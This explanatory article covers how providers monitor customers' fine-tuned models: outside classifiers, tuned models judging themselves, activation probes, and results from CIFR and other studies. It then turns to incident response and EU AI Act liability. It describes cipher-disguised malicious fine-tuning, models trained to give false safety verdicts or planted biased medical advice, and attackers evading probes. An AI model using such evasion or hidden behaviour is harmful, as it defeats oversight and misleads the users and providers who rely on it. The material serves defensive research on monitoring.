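Every prompt to a tuned model passes through the provider's software, which can refuse the prompt, cut off an answer partway through or stop serving the model. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot do any of this to copies people have downloaded.

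When testing a model before release, the provider has to guess which prompts a malicious customer will use, but once the customer starts using the model, the provider receives those prompts. A secret trigger that no test would hit by chance has to appear in a prompt before it can cause harm. Egler and colleagues, whose agent audits models before release, expect that monitoring in use may improve detection further, but leave it to later research.

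Privacy promises limit what a provider can look at. Microsoft doesn't share its customers' traffic with OpenAI, so only Microsoft can monitor the versions of GPT-4o it hosts. An automatic monitor can discard the text and store only a score, but a person investigating an alarm has to see at least the exchange that triggered it. A provider that stores no conversations can still block a harmful answer as the model writes it, but it can't search for earlier harmful answers.

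### Three kinds of monitor

The most familiar monitor is an outside classifier, a separate model that reads the prompts and answers. It may be a small moderation filter or a capable language model told what to look for. The customer's fine-tuning doesn't change the classifier, so the provider can trust its verdicts as much as before. But fine-tuning can teach a model to understand text that an outside classifier can't. A language model is also expensive to run on every request. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, estimate that a monitor as capable as the model it watches could double the cost.

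The provider can also use the tuned model to classify prompts as harmful or harmless. The tuned model can interpret whatever the customer trained it to interpret, but the customer may also have trained it to classify every prompt as harmless.

The third option is a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations. The most basic kind computes

score = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations at one layer, and w and b are values learned from examples that people or other models have labeled harmful or harmless. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. If w · h + b is 3, the score is 0.95, and if it is −3, the score is 0.05. To answer a disguised request, the tuned model has to work out what it means, and a probe may detect that meaning even if the text looks innocent. The customer's job can change the activations, but it can't change the probe.

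### The CIFR benchmark

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra et al., 2025) compared all three kinds of monitor on tuned models. Its benchmark, CIFR, uses the open-weight Llama 3.1 70B in place of a provider's closed model. The researchers ran six harmless jobs covering general questions, protein research and imitation of a stronger model, plus 57 small harmless jobs based on subjects in the MMLU exam. They also ran seven malicious jobs, each teaching the model to understand and answer harmful requests in a different disguised form.

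They trained one probe on the activations of eight tuned models, four from harmless jobs and four from malicious ones. They then tested it on new prompts to these models and on models not used in its training, including three with disguises that were also absent from the training. For comparison, they tested OpenAI's moderation filter, a Claude model from 2024 and the tuned models themselves. In their instructions to Claude and the tuned models, they warned about disguised content and included examples.

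The table shows the share of prompts that each monitor classified correctly, from the tuned model on which it did worst to the one on which it did best. The last column covers models tuned in harmless jobs. These models received both harmless and openly harmful prompts.

| Monitor | Disguised harm, four forms in the probe's training | Disguised harm, three new forms | Models from harmless jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
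| Moderation filter | 0% | 0–0.2% | 65.9–99.8% |
| Outside language model | 45.8–100% | 80.7–100% | 83.0–99.7% |
| Tuned model judging itself | 87.4–99.9% | 88.5–99.7% | 86.0–99.9% |
| Probe | 100% | 96.8–99.5% | 99.6–100% |

The moderation filter caught almost none of the disguised requests, so a provider that relies on such a filter has practically no protection against this kind of attack. The outside language model did much better, but it missed more than half of the requests that used one of the disguises. The tuned models judged themselves surprisingly well, but the malicious jobs had not trained them to give false verdicts, and a real attacker could add that training.

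When the researchers trained the probe only on plain-language requests, it recognized disguised ones poorly. Adding one family of disguises to the training data improved it greatly, and further families helped a little more. A provider that wants such a probe therefore has to run some malicious fine-tuning jobs of its own on the model it sells.

Youstra and colleagues also removed the direction w from the activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this hundreds of times. The first 100 directions all separated harmful prompts from harmless ones almost perfectly. A single probe therefore uses only a small part of the available evidence. Several probes using different directions might be harder to evade, but nobody has shown this yet.

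#### What the benchmark leaves open

The most important limit is that no attacker adapted to the probe. A customer who expects a probe might look for training data or prompts that keep its score low, and the benchmark does not measure how often this would work. The benchmark also covers a narrow range of harms and disguises. The researchers did not train the probe against another method of hiding harmful answers that a different team published at about the same time.

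The probe may partly have learned to recognize disguised text rather than harm, because all the disguised examples it was trained and tested on were harmful. It would still catch these attackers, but it could also produce many false alarms for an honest customer whose application handles encoded text.

False alarms matter more when monitoring models in use than when screening fine-tuning jobs before release, because there are far more requests than jobs. The researchers describe the probe's false positive rate as low to moderate. If an application receives a million harmless requests a day, even a 0.1% rate produces 1,000 false alarms a day. The provider can manage this by counting alarms for each tuned model. At that rate, an honest customer's model would set off about one alarm per 1,000 requests, while a model used mostly for fraud might set off hundreds.

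### Probes on commercial models

Google already uses probes on Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, though the published tests don't cover customers' tuned models. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that their best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a monitor, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until the researchers changed the design. Even the improved probes did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to the defense.

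The best results came from using two monitors in sequence, with a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂:

- If the probe's score is τ₁ or less, the provider allows the request.
- If the score is between τ₁ and τ₂, a language model decides.
- If the score is τ₂ or more, the provider blocks the request.

The language model had to read fewer than 10% of the prompts, and the probe and language model together missed fewer attacks than the language model alone. On tuned models, the language model might wrongly clear a disguised request that the probe was uncertain about. The provider could give the language model a few examples from the training file, which helped Egler and colleagues' auditor decode disguised text.

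*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein et al., 2026) describes a more elaborate probe for Beam, a Reflection AI model with 501 billion weights. The probe scores every token, taking the earlier conversation into account, so it can raise an alarm while the model is still writing. If the model refuses a harmful request, the score should fall again and the refusal can go through.

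Alfano and colleagues set each monitor to flag at most 5% of a collection of difficult harmless conversations. The probe then detected 93.1% of harmful passages, while a language model that read the text detected 72.7%. With one extra processor for the probe, the service produced only 0.6% less text per second. In a replay of attacks that an outside company had developed against Beam, the success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. But attackers in a replay can't respond to the probe, so this result doesn't show how well the probe would work against attackers who can. The researchers also tested only one model, whereas a fine-tuning service may host thousands of variants.

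### One probe for thousands of tuned models

Each customer's fine-tuning job changes the model's activations, so a probe that works on the base model may be less accurate on a tuned one. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can cause this loss, and that retraining the probe on the tuned model's activations recovered most of the lost accuracy. The tuned model therefore still separated the two kinds of text the probe was trained to tell apart, but along a somewhat different direction in its activations. Safety training left probes for refusals fairly stable, while training aimed at privacy did the most harm to probes for private information.

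Other evidence suggests that probes can still work after a model is fine-tuned. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) cites earlier research that found that fine-tuning mostly reuses a model's existing internal computations, and that probes trained on a base model often work on the chat version made from it. Youstra and colleagues' probe also worked on tuned models that were not used to train it, probably because it was trained on several tuned models at once.

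A provider shouldn't assume that either result holds for a particular customer. Before release, it can run a fixed set of harmful and harmless prompts through the tuned model and check whether the probe still distinguishes them. If not, the provider can retrain the probe on that model. This takes little computation, but testing with plain-language prompts won't show whether the probe still works on disguised ones.

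### Harm that no single answer reveals

These monitors would do little to detect the medical assistant that favors one company's drug, because neither the doctor's question nor the answer looks harmful. The provider would have to compare many answers, for example by also sending a sample of the clinics' questions to the base model and counting how often the two models recommend different drugs.

A small sample could easily miss the problem. Suppose the clinics send 100,000 questions and the provider compares 1% of the answers. If one question in 1,000 concerns a patient with the combination of conditions that triggers the bad advice, the sample of 1,000 would contain about one such patient on average, and none in 37% of cases. Even one odd recommendation would not be enough to show a pattern. The provider can improve its chances by searching the training file for unusual combinations and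 sampling more of the questions that resemble them.

### Responding to a confirmed case

Suppose a probe raises alarms on a third of the prompts to one tuned model, and a reviewer confirms that the model is helping with fraud. The provider should first save the evidence, because customers can usually delete their files and models. It needs the training file or grader, the job's settings, the results of earlier checks, the relevant conversations and the tuned model, which takes up little space if the job produced an adapter. The provider's privacy terms should already allow it to keep this material, limit who can see it and set a date for deleting it.

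Saving a copy takes minutes, so it doesn't have to delay disabling the model. To disable it, the provider stops applying the customer's adapter, which doesn't affect other customers. The provider also has to disable the job's other checkpoints and any models the customer trained from them. If an honest company runs the application and one employee tampered with the model, switching it off could leave many end users without a service. The provider could offer the base model as a temporary replacement, but only with the company's agreement, since the base model may handle the task badly.

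The next task is to find related accounts and jobs. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) reports that connecting accounts and patterns of behavior has exposed links between seemingly unrelated activities. A fine-tuning provider can also search for near copies of the training file. If it has promised not to keep these files, it could compare the adapters instead, since jobs with similar data may move the weights in similar directions. A match would be a reason to investigate an account, but not enough by itself to close it.

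The case also reveals a weakness in the earlier checks. Engineers should find out which checks the job passed and why, then fix them and test them on many harmless jobs to make sure they don't block honest customers. They should also run the revised checks on all the tuned models already in use. A provider that hasn't kept the training files can still test the models themselves.

#### Whom to tell

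Whom the provider should notify depends on the harm. If the customer was the victim of an employee or a stolen login, the provider should explain what happened and help the customer warn end users. If the customer planted the behavior, the provider may have to contact end users without the customer's help. Other companies may also need to act. When OpenAI found people using ChatGPT to develop the ScopeCreep malware, it banned all the associated accounts and worked with the code host to take down the malicious repository, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*. In another case, OpenAI shared the attackers' malicious code with the security community.

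According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the EU's AI Act requires companies whose models carry "systemic risk" (broadly, the most capable ones) to report serious incidents and possible remedies to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A model's developer and the cloud company that hosts it should agree beforehand on who files the report and what evidence they may share.

#### Paying researchers who find flaws

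Outside researchers can find weaknesses before criminals do, but testing a fine-tuning service looks like attacking it, so researchers risk losing their accounts unless the provider gives them permission. A reward program should therefore state which tests the provider allows, promise not to punish people who follow the rules, and pay for flaws in the data checks and monitors as well as ordinary software bugs. It should also set a deadline for repairs. Google limited its training settings about five months after Labunets and colleagues reported that its loss values helped attackers, and others could have found the same flaw in the meantime.

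### Documented abuse and research demonstrations

The malicious jobs that Qi, Yang, Egler and their colleagues ran on commercial services were all research tests, so they show what a customer could do at the time but not how many have tried.

Most publicly reported cases of real abuse don't involve fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts over 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a group linked to the Russian network Rybar that used ChatGPT to translate and write social media posts. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another group that invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to promote an influencer's criticism of the United States. Like the developers of ScopeCreep, both groups worked through ChatGPT, which doesn't offer fine-tuning.

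These cases suggest that many malicious users get what they want from ordinary prompts, but they don't rule out that criminals have tuned closed models. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft publish their own threat reports, and any company may withhold a case that would reveal a weakness in its checks or a customer's private data. A provider may also see only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers sometimes use different AI models at different stages.

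A simple calculation shows how much a lack of reports could reveal. Suppose customers run k malicious jobs, providers recognize a share d of them, and they publish a share r of the cases they recognize. If the jobs are independent, the chance that the public hears of none is

(1 − d × r)ᵏ

With d = 50% and r = 10%, the chance of hearing about none of the malicious jobs is 36% if there were 20 and 0.6% if there were 100. Hearing about none would therefore be compatible with a few dozen malicious jobs but would make hundreds unlikely. If providers recognized only 5% of the jobs, the chance of hearing about none of 100 would rise to 61%. Nobody outside the companies knows d or r, so the absence of a public case is weak evidence that fine-tuning services are safe. A provider could make that absence more informative by publishing how many jobs it investigates and how many it confirms as malicious,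 even if it describes none of them.

### Who is answerable for a tuned model

Terms of use like Thinking Machines Lab's, which make customers responsible for their products, partly settle who is liable when a tuned model causes harm. But a patient who gets bad advice from a tuned medical assistant never agreed to those terms, so whether the patient can sue the firm offering the assistant, the provider or both depends on the law.

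#### When a customer becomes a "provider" under EU law

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, including keeping technical documentation and having a copyright policy. Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A customer who modifies such a model can become the legal provider of the new version, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when.

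In general, the modification has to change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk significantly. As an indication of this, the European Commission compares the amount of computation used in training:

computation for the modification > ⅓ × computation for the original model

If customers don't know the second figure and can't estimate it, they use a fixed threshold instead. This is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

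Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less computation than the threshold requires. For a given model, computation grows roughly in proportion to the amount of training text. If the original developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, a customer would need about 5 trillion to reach the threshold. A warranty file with 1,000 conversations of 500 tokens each, used for three epochs, amounts to 1.5 million tokens, less than one three-millionth of that. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently qualify and that it may change its approach as the technology develops.

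Computation is a poor measure of danger because a very small fine-tuning job can remove most of a model's refusals. If the model is highly capable, such a job could arguably change its systemic risk significantly. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's guide, treats significant change as the core test and the computation figure as a rule of thumb, so a tiny malicious job might make the customer a provider. The Commission's FAQ describes customers as becoming providers only when they exceed the computation threshold. Neither the FAQ nor the guidelines can settle the matter, because the guidelines aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

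#### What remains with the original provider

Below the threshold, responsibility for compliance implicitly stays with the original provider, according to another law firm's analysis, Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). Orrick sees an exception if the modified model goes on the market under the customer's own name or trademark, which could matter to a firm that sells its tuned model as its own product.

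According to a footnote in the guidelines, whether the customer or the original provider counts as having modified the model depends on the case, and an important factor may be who controls the weights, "for example, in case of fine-tuning via API". On a closed service, the provider controls them. If the law treats the provider as having modified the model, the tuned model may count as part of the original model's life cycle. The provider of a model with systemic risk must keep assessing and reducing that risk throughout the life cycle, so it would then find it hard to argue that monitoring tuned models is the customer's job.

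A customer who isn't the legal provider of the model can still have duties. A firm that builds a medical assistant on a tuned model and sells it in the EU may be the provider of an AI system, for which the AI Act has separate rules. The Commission's guidelines cover only that Act, and other laws may give patients or authors claims against the firm or the company offering the fine-tuning API.

#### The position in late 2026

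In May 2026 the Commission's website still listed the July 2025 version of the guidelines, but enforcement has since begun. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million. According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on August 24.

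Companies that put a model on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to make it comply. GPT-4o is one of these models, and both OpenAI and Microsoft plan to switch off their customers' tuned versions of it before that deadline.
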